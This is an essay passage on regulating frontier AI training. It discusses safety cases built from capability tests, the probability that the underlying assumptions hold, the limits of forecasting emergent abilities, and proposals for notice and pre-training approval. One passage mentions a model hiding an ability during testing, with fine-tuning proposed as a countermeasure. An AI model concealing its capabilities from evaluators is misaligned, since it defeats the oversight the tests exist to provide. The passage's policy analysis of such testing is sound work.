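Step 1 is a test result, and step 2 follows from it by arithmetic. Steps 3 to 6 are assumptions about what the test would have revealed and how long the result will stay valid. If a regulator is 90% sure of each of these four assumptions, and they are independent, the chance that all four are true is 0.9^4, or 66%. If the developer runs 3,000 attempts instead of 300 and they all fail, the limit in step 2 falls to 0.1%, but the chance that at least one assumption is false stays at 34%.

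A developer can also gather evidence for the assumptions. It could run the simulation with another model known to be good at cyberattacks. If that model also fails, the simulation may be broken or contain an obstacle that most real networks lack. The developer could also make the task easier by starting its own model halfway through the attack. If the model still fails every time, a new tool would have to improve it a lot to make it dangerous. Fine-tuning the model on solved examples would make it harder for the model to hide an ability. None of this proves that the model is harmless, but a regulator can see which step is weakest and ask for more work on it, which is much harder to do when a framework promises only "appropriate testing".

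Before training, however, there is no model to test, so the developer would have to replace the first step with a forecast. Snell and colleagues' fine-tuning method could predict whether an ability would emerge in a model trained with at most about four times as much compute, and only if somebody had already named that ability. A developer planning a run ten times as large as its last one couldn't be sure which abilities the new model would lack.

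Belfield proposes that developers submit evidence of expected capabilities and risks, details of their security, and plans for testing. A company can prepare the security details and testing plans without a theory of emergence. It can commit to testing the model at set points during training and state which results would make it stop. A regulator can check those commitments, but the predicted capabilities would often be guesses.

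Notice alone would also be useful and take little effort. Belfield points out that the largest training runs take months, and a government could use that time to adapt existing tests or find testers with the right expertise, though probably not to run a new trial with people.

Approval before training is much harder to justify without better forecasts. Belfield would have regulators stop a run unless they are assured that the risks are low enough, but they could rarely be sure of this for a model larger than any before it. Demanding strong evidence would block most of the largest runs, including many that would have produced harmless models, while regulators who accepted weak evidence would approve nearly everything, and companies could cite the approval as a sign that their models were safe.
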